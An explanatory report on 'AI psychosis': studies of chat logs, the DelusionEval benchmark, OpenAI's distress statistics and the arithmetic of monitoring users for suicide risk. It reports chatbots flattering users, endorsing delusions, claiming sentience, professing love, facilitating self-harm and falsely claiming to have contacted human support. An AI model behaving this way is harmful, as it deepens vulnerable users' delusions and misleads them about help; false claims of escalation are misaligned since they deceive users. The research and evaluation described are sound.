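Of the common signals, claims of sentience look the most useful for monitoring. They appeared in nearly every log, and Gemini identified them reliably. A general-purpose chatbot has no good reason to say it is sentient outside fiction, whereas praise is part of most friendly conversations. Moore and colleagues recommend that such chatbots never claim to be sentient or express romantic interest in users. If a company trained its chatbot to follow that rule, any claim of sentience it still made would also show that the training had failed.

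The study also measured how chatbots responded to suicidal and violent statements. Within three messages of a suicidal statement, they discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent statements, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. The 33.3% figure is uncertain because only two users made five or more violent statements and the researchers relied on Gemini to label the replies. When people checked ten replies Gemini had labeled as facilitating violence, they agreed with the label for three.

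### Patterns that develop over a conversation

Fifteen of the 19 users sent the chatbot at least five romantic messages. After such a message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

Conversations also tended to continue longer after these exchanges. For each message, the researchers counted how many more followed in the same conversation, then compared messages with and without a given code at the same relative point. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

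This doesn't prove that declarations of love keep people talking, because the researchers' calculation did not adjust for differences between users. It may partly compare people who have long romantic conversations with people who have short practical ones. Romantic messages made up 9.1% of the chatbot's messages when averaged across users but about 21% when all the logs were pooled, so they were concentrated among the heaviest users.

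Either explanation would make the pattern useful for monitoring, but software would have to track the whole conversation to detect it. "I love you" is harmless on its own, and people type it to chatbots as a joke. It becomes more worrying if the chatbot says it back, claims to have feelings and is still talking to the same user a thousand messages later.

Sometimes even examining a whole conversation would be too little. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, although the longest had 5,067. One user asked the chatbot to write a ritual text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. Others invented rituals and coded messages for the same purpose. If a program examined each conversation separately, the relationship would look new each time. Grouping the conversations by account would connect them.

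*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to study how the user and the chatbot each kept a delusion going. In its statistical model, a delusional message raises the odds that later messages will also be delusional, and the effect fades with each turn. The study separately estimated the user's effect on the chatbot, the chatbot's effect on the user, and the effect of each on their own later messages. The model fitted the logs clearly worse without the chatbot's effect on the user, as expected if the two reinforce each other.

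Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted longer. The effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones lasted longest, taking about two and a half turns to fall by half. New delusional replies usually arrived before the effect of the old ones had worn off, so the effects added up. On average, their combined effect tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional, while the user's earlier messages raised those odds by about a quarter.

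The model shows that some messages predict others, but not that they cause them. A long discussion of an imaginary invention would produce delusional messages on both sides for as long as it lasted, even if no message influenced another. If earlier messages do influence later ones, though, one delusional reply is a warning that the next several may be delusional too, and a chatbot needs to be able to change course after a bad reply as well as avoid writing one. That influence would also help explain why Brooks got a sensible answer from a second chatbot.

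### Whether the labels could find other users

All the logs came from volunteers who reported harm to themselves or a relative, and the researchers had no ordinary logs for comparison. Their percentages, like Adler's, therefore cannot show how many contented users would have similar scores. Moore and colleagues state that their codes describe these participants and should not be used to tell delusional conversations from harmless ones, since several of the behaviours occur in both.

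*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a larger survey, provides a partial check on whether these 19 people are typical. It analysed 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Among the 102 accounts that described delusions, 46% involved a belief that the AI was conscious and 16% involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. In the logs, the figure for each was nine in 19 (47%). The logs may therefore contain an unusually large share of people who believed they had made a discovery, although the two teams defined their themes differently. The survey's respondents were also volunteers, so it can't show how common either belief is among all users.

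Using the labels to find unknown users with delusions would produce many false positives. Even in these logs, where delusions were common, human judgement disagreed with about a third of the user messages that Gemini marked as delusional. Mehta and colleagues warn against using their method for diagnosis, for screening the population or for automatic penalties. They note that it may misclassify religious and culturally specific statements, and that a label could stigmatise the person who receives it.

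Even a more accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms if delusions were rare in the text it checked. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a classifier trained on Reddit posts that, in a test, found 88% of the delusion-related posts and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. Delusion-related posts made up a large share of that test. If they were one in 1,000, a classifier with the same error rates would be right about once in every 24 alarms. The test's labels were also based on the forum each post appeared in, and human readers disagreed with those labels on 20 of 100 posts.

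Moore and colleagues suggest using their labels for broad statistics or as a filter before a person reads the conversation. They also propose that crisis responders could review flagged chats and speak to the user there, because many participants went through repeated crises while using a chatbot that could already give out a helpline number. A false positive would then take away some privacy and use a reviewer's time, but would not send police to anyone's home. The researchers also want companies to share anonymised records of borderline cases that did not end in harm, which would start to provide the missing comparison group.

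### Replaying the conversations to newer models

In August 2026 several of the same researchers published *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether other models would behave better in these conversations. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 of the users' logs and replayed them to 16 models available in the spring of 2026. They tested two of the models at two levels of reasoning effort.

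For each message from the user, the model being tested read the original excerpt up to that point and wrote one reply. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, checked the reply for one of 16 behaviours taken from the earlier study. The researchers then discarded the reply, restored the original chatbot's answer and moved on to the user's next message. Every model therefore responded to the same conversation, but no model's replies could improve what followed.

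The table shows how often some of the models displayed four behaviours. A higher figure is better only in the last column.

| Source of the replies | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85% | 81% | 91% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
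| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 72% | 37% |

All the models did better than the original chatbots on the first three behaviours, but this is weak evidence of progress because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. Almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, and it too scored much lower on these behaviours when the researchers ran it again. The rerun may also have lacked ChatGPT's memory and other instructions that shaped the original replies.

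The GPT-4o rerun is a fairer standard for judging newer models. Compared with it, GPT-5.4 was a large improvement, Claude Opus 4.7 was a smaller one, and Grok 4.20 was worse on the first three behaviours. An OpenAI model did the scoring, and OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, so a second judge would make the ranking more convincing. In an earlier check, GPT-5.1 matched human labels about as well as Gemini did.

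The researchers tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the updates of spring 2025. It scored about 50% across the four behaviours grouped as delusional, compared with 32% for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. So GPT-4o was apparently already more likely to join in a delusion months before OpenAI released GG or HH, although the later updates may have made it worse.

Newer and larger models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and GPT-5.4 Mini did slightly better than the full GPT-5.4 on most delusional and romantic behaviours. A model that rarely endorsed delusions could still respond poorly to self-harm. The smallest Qwen model, from China's Alibaba, endorsed delusions in only 9% of replies but discouraged self-harm in just 6%.

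More reasoning made little difference, and the larger Qwen model's written reasoning shows one way it could fail. When a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception", the model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but could be alive "within the narrative". It then called the user "my love" and described the journey as the mission it was born for. The user may not have thought of the conversation as a story.

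### Longer histories

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation preceding each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that discouraged self-harm fell from 70% to 59%. Delusional and romantic or friendly behaviour became more common, even after the researchers adjusted for how often it appeared in the earlier replies. A safety test that uses only short conversations would therefore overstate this model's safety.

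Another experiment found that a long history could make some models safer. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models increasing amounts of one simulated conversation in which a user's delusion steadily escalated. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the history grew, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. The steady escalation may have made the danger easier to recognise than in real logs, where talk of a new universe can appear between a workout and a lunch recipe. The two teams also tested different OpenAI models, so their results may differ for more than one reason.

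Neither result shows exactly what a person using the ordinary app would see. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some in ChatGPT and some through OpenAI's interface for software developers (the API). The same models behaved very differently in the two settings. Outside researchers usually test through the API because they can automate it. OpenAI could replay the logs inside ChatGPT, with its memory and hidden instructions switched on. The excerpts are available to researchers who accept Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026), which restricts access because the conversations came from real people.

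## OpenAI's count of users in distress, October 2025

Researchers outside the companies could describe delusional spirals in detail, but they could not tell how many people were in one. In August 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that health experts did not yet have definitive data on how often these experiences occurred. OpenAI had all its users' conversations, and on 27 October it published its first estimates of how many users were in distress.

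### The three rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users and of messages that showed each kind of sign of distress. Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used that figure to turn the rates into numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People a week |
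|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows together would overstate the total, because some users appear in more than one.

The share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Probably more than 1.2 million people therefore expressed suicidal thoughts in some way. If all the flagged messages came from the 1.2 million users with explicit signs, those users would have averaged a third as many flagged messages as the average user has messages of any kind. Either suicide took up a large part of their conversations, or many of the flagged messages came from other users.

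The 560,000 figure is based on OpenAI's published rate of emergencies, so it doesn't measure how many users had delusional spirals. OpenAI's definitions also covered isolated delusions, but as a less severe sign. The figure might therefore have left out Allan Brooks, who spent three weeks discussing a formula with ChatGPT, while it would have included someone with a long-standing psychotic illness even if ChatGPT had responded well.

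The rates also don't show how much distress ChatGPT caused. Platformer cited a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a full year and one age group, so it isn't directly comparable with a weekly rate for all users. But any service with 800 million users would have many suicidal people among them.

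Some clinicians thought OpenAI was understating the danger. They told The New York Times, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, that the people most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation included those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people. This is an estimate of how many people might be susceptible, most of whom will never have a crisis, whereas OpenAI estimated how many showed signs of one in a single week.

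### How OpenAI made the count

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of sensitive conversation and asked outside clinicians to review them. Its detection system then flagged conversations that seemed to match. To report a share of users as well as a share of messages, the company must have grouped the flags by account, at least for a sample of users and a single week.

OpenAI called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later figures might not be comparable. Because so few conversations qualify, a small change in how the system measures them can change the rate substantially.

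The main difficulty, according to the footnotes, is that a detection system has to trade precision, the share of its flags that are correct, against recall, the share of true cases it finds. OpenAI wrote that it had to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the true cases. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

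The same problem could make the 0.15% figure much too high or much too low. Suppose only 0.05% of users expressed suicidal plans, and the system found them all but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest. It would report 0.15%, and two-thirds of the people it flagged would be false positives. If every flag were correct but the system found only half the true cases, the real rate would be 0.3%, or 2.4 million people. OpenAI did not publish the system's precision or recall, or state whether it had corrected the rates for errors.

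### The missing comparison

Steven Adler responded in The New York Times the day after OpenAI's announcement. He welcomed the figures as a first step but objected that OpenAI had given no rates from earlier months, according to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*.

By the time OpenAI counted, in October 2025, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, and OpenAI had updated it on 3 October to handle distress better. The published rates therefore can't show whether more users had signs of psychosis in the spring, when ChatGPT was at its most sycophantic. A much higher rate in May would have been evidence that the model was making people worse, though the mix of users might also have changed. OpenAI could probably have measured the May rate by running the same system on stored conversations.

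Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, linked the announcement to Adler's earlier warning that companies prefer to publish what reflects well on them. She pointed out that OpenAI advertised a 65% to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory replies in the announcement's subtitle. OpenAI measured that reduction against the August version of GPT-5 but did not publish the starting rate. A 65% fall could mean that bad replies went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one relevant conversation a week, there would still be 42,000 bad replies a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

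OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August model gave acceptable replies in only 27% of a new set of tests involving delusions, psychosis or mania, compared with 93% for the October model. OpenAI had released the August model before these tests existed. It built the tests from cases its models were handling badly, so the 27% figure does not measure how the August model performed in ordinary conversations. Still, OpenAI published this unflattering figure, which a company intent on hiding its failures would have left out.

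Outsiders could not check any of this. MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes researchers who had no access to company data and so had chatbots play distressed users, based on 18 publicly reported cases. This simulation can test how a chatbot responds to a person in crisis, but it can't measure how many people are in crisis. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames the lack of knowledge partly on the companies' "intentional opacity".

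### Later counts

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release new data within six months or a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates of distress. In August 2026, an NPR article on Hawaii Public Radio's website still relied on the October rate, which at 900 million users gives 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure assumes the rate stayed the same for ten months, though OpenAI retired GPT-4o during that time.

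The closest thing to a second count comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied Claude and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.08%) in December 2025. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% is probably a coincidence, because Anthropic counted conversations instead of people and looked for the potential to distort someone's beliefs, which need not involve mental illness.

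The same study measured how many users seemed to be in vulnerable circumstances, such as an acute crisis or a major upheaval. The Decoder reported that at the measured rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 300,000 involving severe vulnerability, or about one in 330. Anthropic also tracked its rates over a year, the kind of comparison Adler had wanted from OpenAI, though only in conversations that users had rated.

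### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

Six weeks before OpenAI published its rates, Altman made a much rougher estimate of how many ChatGPT users die by suicide. In an interview with Tucker Carlson, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that 15,000 people a week kill themselves worldwide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT. From these figures he estimated that 1,500 people a week had used it and still killed themselves. "They probably talked about it," he added, and "we probably didn't save their lives."

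The first figure is slightly high. Roytburg (2025), in *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*, compared it with the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, which is about 13,800 a week. A tenth of that is nearly 1,400.

The second step is weaker because it assumes that ChatGPT users kill themselves at the same rate as everyone else. They probably differ from the world's population in age, income and country, and people in despair may be more likely than others to confide in a chatbot. Altman was guessing when he said that most of the 1,500 had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. His total includes people who used it only for recipes or homework, and it does not imply that ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths. Although the total is an estimate rather than a measurement, it is still useful for working out what a search for people in danger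 would involve.

### One in 800

If 1,500 of 800 million users die by suicide in a week, the base rate is about one in 533,000. If all 1,500 had written explicitly about their plans that week, they would all be among the 1.2 million people OpenAI's system found, and one in 800 of those people would die within the week.

Assuming that all 1,500 were in the group is the most favourable assumption for a monitoring system. Austin Gordon, according to his mother, told ChatGPT that he did not want to die, and some people never mention suicide to it. If only half of the 1,500 were in the group, the figure would be one in 1,600.

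Most of the other 799 are in some danger too. A woman who writes that she plans to kill herself needs help whether or not she dies that week. But if a reviewer were trying to identify people about to die, nearly everyone under review would be a false positive.

Reading 1.2 million cases a week at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or the full-time work of 2,500 people. Each reviewer would read 480 cases a week and, even on the favourable assumption, would in five weeks come across three people who were about to die. Including the 560,000 users with possible psychosis or mania would require up to 1,170 more reviewers, depending on how much the groups overlap.

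Five minutes is also very little time to review a long chat history. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025, left nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, according to the NPR article. The estimate leaves out supervisors, training and the night shifts that a case like Zane Shamblin's would have required. OpenAI would also need reviewers who could read many languages.

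A company of OpenAI's size could probably hire 2,500 people, so cost alone doesn't justify reading none of the conversations. The stronger objection is that staff would be reading some of the most private conversations of more than a million people a week, nearly all of whom would have lived anyway.

### Ranking accounts by trend

OpenAI could shorten the list by ranking accounts according to how fast they were getting worse. A rise in flags like Adam Raine's would put an account near the top, while a crime novelist's flags would probably go up and down with the plot. Reviewers would start with the steepest and most sustained increases. Each case would take longer because judging a trend means reading messages from several weeks. The table therefore also shows the staff required at 30 minutes per case.

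| Share of the 1.2 million reviewed | Accounts a week | Reviewers at 5 minutes each | Reviewers at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200,000 | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 250 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 125 | 750 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 25 | 150 |

OpenAI has not published the share of these accounts whose flags keep rising for several weeks, so outsiders cannot tell which row is realistic. If the share were 1%, a team of 150 could spend half an hour on each of those accounts. OpenAI has the means to calculate it, since its earlier study of emotional use fitted trend lines to the conversations of about 6,000 people.

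A weekly rate doesn't show whether the same people are counted every week. If most of the 1.2 million are long-term users with recurring suicidal thoughts, a reviewer who has already read an account would need to check only what was new. If most are different people each week, many millions would appear on the list in a year, and few would have enough history to show a trend.

A short list is useful only if the people most at risk are on it. Alice Carrier, with about two disclosures a month, might never have ranked high. Someone who writes about suicide every day for a year would also have a flat trend, despite being in serious danger. OpenAI would need to test its ranking against what later happened to users, but it usually doesn't learn when a user dies.

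### How well suicide can be predicted

Medical researchers have tried this kind of ranking with health records, where they can check who later died. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed groups of patients over time, the algorithms identified only 45% of those who later died by suicide and wrongly marked about 5% of everyone else as high risk.

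In one of the better results, which covered patients who had visited mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. If a ranking of ChatGPT accounts worked equally well among the 1.2 million, the top 60,000 would include 720 of Altman's 1,500, or one in 83, compared with one in 800 across the whole group. The ranking would still miss 780 people, and nobody has shown that trends in chat messages predict suicide as well as medical records do.

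Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get intensive treatment. About one person in 10,000 in the general population dies by suicide each year. At that rate, between 0.06% and 0.10% of the people an algorithm marked as high risk would die by suicide within the year. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so even these results may be too optimistic.

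The review's figures can also be used to test the assumption behind one in 800, that all 1,500 people were among OpenAI's 1.2 million. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more likely people who later die are to be flagged than people who don't. For suicide, the average ratio was about 10. The assumption implies a ratio of about 670, because everyone who died would have been flagged, compared with only 0.15% of other users. With a ratio of 10, only about 22 of the 1,500 would be among the 1.2 million, and one in 53,000 of those flagged would die that week.

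Most of the algorithms used hospital and insurance records to make predictions weeks or months ahead. A message like Shamblin's, saying he was going to kill himself that night, should be a far stronger signal than an old diagnosis. The research is therefore better evidence against scoring a user's long-term risk than against responding to a stated plan.

*The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a review of 104 studies, found that on average 41% of the people whom algorithms marked as positive were true cases. This looks more encouraging than the other results, but the review included studies of suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than suicide. Spittal and colleagues also warn that many studies use samples in which half the people are known cases. An algorithm's positive results will be right far more often in such a sample than among ordinary users, even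 if it makes the same kinds of error.

### What a wrong alarm costs

The harm from a false positive depends on what the company does next. If OpenAI had asked the police to visit 1% of the 1.2 million, officers would have made 12,000 visits a week. If those people were chosen at random, only one in 800, or 15, would have been about to die. Even a selection method ten times better than chance would have found only 150, and the other 11,850 visits would have gone to people who were not about to die. Some of those people would have needed help, but many would have been visited because of a story, a joke or a thought they had no intention of acting on.

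Altman told Carlson that ChatGPT would suggest a suicide hotline but not call the authorities. He thought it would be reasonable to call them when a young person talked seriously about suicide and OpenAI could not reach the parents. He said this would be a change for the company, because users' privacy was "really important", and was not yet its final position.

Fear of being reported might also have kept Rottenberg from confiding in ChatGPT. But she confided in no one else, so her parents, her best friend and her therapist, who could have helped her, did not know how ill she was.

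A list of people who seem suicidal would be dangerous if others obtained it. When Carlson asked whether the authorities could demand to see what someone had typed into ChatGPT, Altman said they could. He wanted the law to protect conversations with AI as it does those with doctors and lawyers. Without that protection, a wrong risk score could affect someone long after the conversation.

Failing to flag someone as high risk can also cause harm. Spittal and colleagues worry that risk assessment is falsely reassuring and distracts services from giving everyone proper care. If a company relied on such a score to decide who got a careful reply, most of the people who later die would not get one, because the algorithms mark more than half of them as low risk.

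### Responses that can tolerate mistakes

A company can still act on weak evidence when the action is easy and does little harm. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude conversations that displays a banner with links to crisis services. By design, the banner appears for users who may be suicidal, but also for people asking how to help someone else and people writing fiction centred on suicide. Anthropic has therefore chosen to accept many false positives. Its published account of these safeguards doesn't include the number of users who see the banner.

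Changing the chatbot's reply, as OpenAI did in its October update, has even fewer drawbacks. A chatbot can reply carefully without refusing. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research and responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately in only 86% of scenarios.

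The right reply isn't always obvious. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Platformer criticised one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user says they prefer talking to AI. ChatGPT recommends real people but then asks what makes talking to it feel better, which invites the user to stay and praise the chatbot.

A less expensive intervention can be worthwhile even when the algorithm that identifies people at risk is less accurate. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which contacting patients and following up could be cost-effective even if the algorithm found only 17% of those at risk, provided it wrongly flagged no more than 5% of the rest. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the algorithm had to find 36%. A message inside ChatGPT costs far less than either, so it could be worth sending on even weaker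 evidence, as long as it does some good.

Responses that do little harm when shown to the wrong person are also easy to ignore. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to make it easier to reach help, such as a button that calls a hotline or messages an emergency contact without opening another app. Showing the button to someone who did not need it would do little harm, because nothing happens unless the user presses it. But that also means it would not help someone who was avoiding the people who would have come, as Shamblin was in his last weeks.

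## Reports that reached families, clinicians, journalists and regulators

When OpenAI published its first count of users in distress in October 2025, relatives, doctors, reporters and a US government agency had already been receiving accounts of chatbot-related delusions for months. One Danish psychiatrist had been receiving them for two years.

### What was public before the summer of 2025

Psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He has since received many inquiries from users and especially from their relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Most other early accounts went to people who made them public only much later.

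| When | What was reported | Who received it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to June 2025 | Possible harm to 38 psychiatric patients | Hospital staff in Denmark | Early 2026 |
| February to April 2025 | Five complaints about ChatGPT | US Federal Trade Commission | August 2025 |
| March 2025 | Emails from users in awe of ChatGPT | Sam Altman and others | November 2025 |
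| April 2025 | A British man's psychosis after heavy use of Grok | His doctors | April 2026 |
| May and June 2025 | Accounts from users, partners and parents | Reporters | May and June 2025 |

A worried relative searching for information in April 2025 could have found Østergaard's hypothesis, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death and jokes about ChatGPT's flattery. Little of this suggested that middle-aged people with jobs were becoming delusional.

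The press began reporting cases in May. Rolling Stone interviewed people whose partners had developed spiritual delusions, including a teacher whose partner came to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor, according to PsyPost. In June The New York Times described Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues write that he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. On 28 June Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'* summarised a Futurism article based on interviews with spouses, friends, children and parents.

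### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, a Canadian in his twenties, founded the Human Line Project in March 2025 to support people harmed by chatbots. According to VICE's *The Human Line Project Is Basically AA for People Addicted to AI*, a member of his family had gone to hospital with a delusion that Brisson blamed on AI, and he asked on Reddit whether others had been through something similar. A Toronto man who met him there told Futurism that it was "incredibly validating" to hear from someone with the same experience.

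The Logic reports that the group's staff and volunteers also search Reddit and other forums for stories of harm, then send questionnaires to the victims or to worried friends and relatives. The questions cover whether the person has lost a job or gone to hospital, whether they believe the AI is conscious, and how their behaviour has changed.

By late 2025 the group had documented more than 240 cases. Chandra and colleagues put the total at almost 300 in February 2026, and a BBC article carried by Hiru News put it at 414 cases in 31 countries by May. A Guardian article from March, quoted by Irish Tech News, lists 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests among the group's stories.

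The group was becoming better known, so the rise from 240 to 414 does not show that delusions became more common. Brisson told The Logic that his group had referred 12 of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, and some of the people the BBC interviewed were members. A reader who treats the group's count, the log study and the press interviews as independent sources will therefore count some people more than once.

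### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law and accepts complaints about almost any product. Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT from the previous year through a freedom of information request and reported on them in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Some were about trouble cancelling subscriptions, fake ChatGPT websites and bad advice about cleaning a washing machine. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the FTC alleging that a chatbot had caused or amplified delusions or paranoia.

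In March 2025, a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. He had been using her computer, which is probably how she knew. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. The company had a web form for reporting policy violations, but a frightened parent might not have recognised it as the place to ask for help.

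According to a complaint sent to the FTC from Pennsylvania, ChatGPT repeatedly told a chronically ill user between 3 and 5 April that it had passed the problem to human support and was contacting staff every hour. It later said that it had contacted nobody. In the following months, ChatGPT made similar false promises of human help to Allan Brooks and Zane Shamblin. The FTC already had this complaint when Brooks's spiral began.

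Two other complaints would have given an official looking for fraud little to act on, though a psychiatrist might have worried about the writers. A user in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing a "soulprint", then wrote of feeling very alone and asked for help. A complaint from Washington state was presented as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote part of it. Gizmodo could not verify any of the complaints because the FTC had removed the names.

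A Virginia user in their early sixties, who had stayed awake for more than 24 hours in fear of assassination, sent the FTC a complaint that should have gone to OpenAI. The user asked for someone at the company to make contact and for the case to go to its Trust & Safety leadership. The FTC told FedScoop that complaint data help it direct investigations and warn consumers about fraud, but did not say whether it was using them to investigate any AI service. No public information shows whether the FTC passed the complaints on to OpenAI.

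### Emails to a reporter

Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who wrote about Torres, said ChatGPT had repeatedly suggested that people in distress or caught up in conspiracy theories contact her. The chatbot described her as "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. OpenAI could have found at least some of these people by searching ChatGPT's replies for her name. This would have been an unusually easy sign to detect, since few ordinary conversations end with advice to email a particular journalist.

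By November 2025 Hill and a colleague had counted nearly 50 crises. If some of these cases came from users who emailed Hill on ChatGPT's recommendation, the count depends partly on which reporter ChatGPT recommended, and is even less useful for estimating how common such crises are.

Articles also helped users recognise what was happening to them. Michigan Public reports that a man called James read a Times article that mentioned the support group Brooks had helped found. He sent the article to friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but had not realised how absorbed he was. James contacted the group and later became one of its moderators.

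Reporters sometimes got answers from OpenAI when users could not. The company responded to The Wall Street Journal about Stein-Erik Soelberg, but it had not answered Gizmodo's questions about the FTC complaints before Gizmodo published its article.

### Why the people affected did not tell the company

Users who believe a chatbot's flattery seldom complain about it. They may complain about something else instead, as the North Carolina user did about stolen ideas. Relatives can see that a user has changed but usually cannot read the chats.

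An Observer investigation from April 2026, also titled *AI Psychosis*, shows how long it can take to connect a person's symptoms to their chatbot use. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England, began using xAI's chatbot Grok to research ways of earning money from home. He was soon talking to it for hours a day, and then he stopped sleeping. His family called paramedics and took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home each time. Meanwhile, his family encouraged him to use his laptop because it was the only thing that kept him still. His partner did not understand what Grok was.

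Jim suspected the chatbot but could not explain his fear clearly enough for anyone to follow. In April 2025 he damaged a neighbour's property and begged the police to take him to jail, hoping to force a medical assessment. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act and let him keep his devices. From the hospital he told Grok that he had been detained. Grok advised him on how to appeal, then kept answering his increasingly odd questions.

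xAI's records contained a plain statement that Jim was in a psychiatric hospital, months before his doctors linked his illness to the chatbot. Jim made the link himself after an article about Brisson's group appeared on his new phone. He spoke to Brisson and then told his mental health worker, who agreed that his experience fitted other cases. xAI did not respond when the Observer asked for comment.

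People who recover do not always report promptly either. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt after months of conversations in which, he alleges, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he was Jesus. He needed six months to bring himself to read the chat logs and sued in July 2026, according to International Business Times' *Man Sues OpenAI After Claiming ChatGPT Fueled Belief He Was Jesus*. After a death, the family has to find the chats before they can report them. Shamblin's parents took two months to find them, and Juliana Peralta's took far longer.

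Some reports did reach OpenAI. Altman asked colleagues to look into the March 2025 emails, and support staff sent Brooks generic replies. There is no public evidence that OpenAI checked on the sender's safety in either case.

US drug companies have to record and pass on reports of serious side effects even if they doubt the drug was responsible. Dohnány and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots fall outside the rules for medical software because companies do not market them as medical products. In Psychiatric Times (2025), psychiatrists complained that chatbot companies did not track harm carefully or report it openly.

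### What psychiatric records show

Researchers can look for harm in doctors' notes without relying on people to come forward. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, dating from September 2022 to June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings in more than ten million notes (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). The search found 181 notes about 126 patients.

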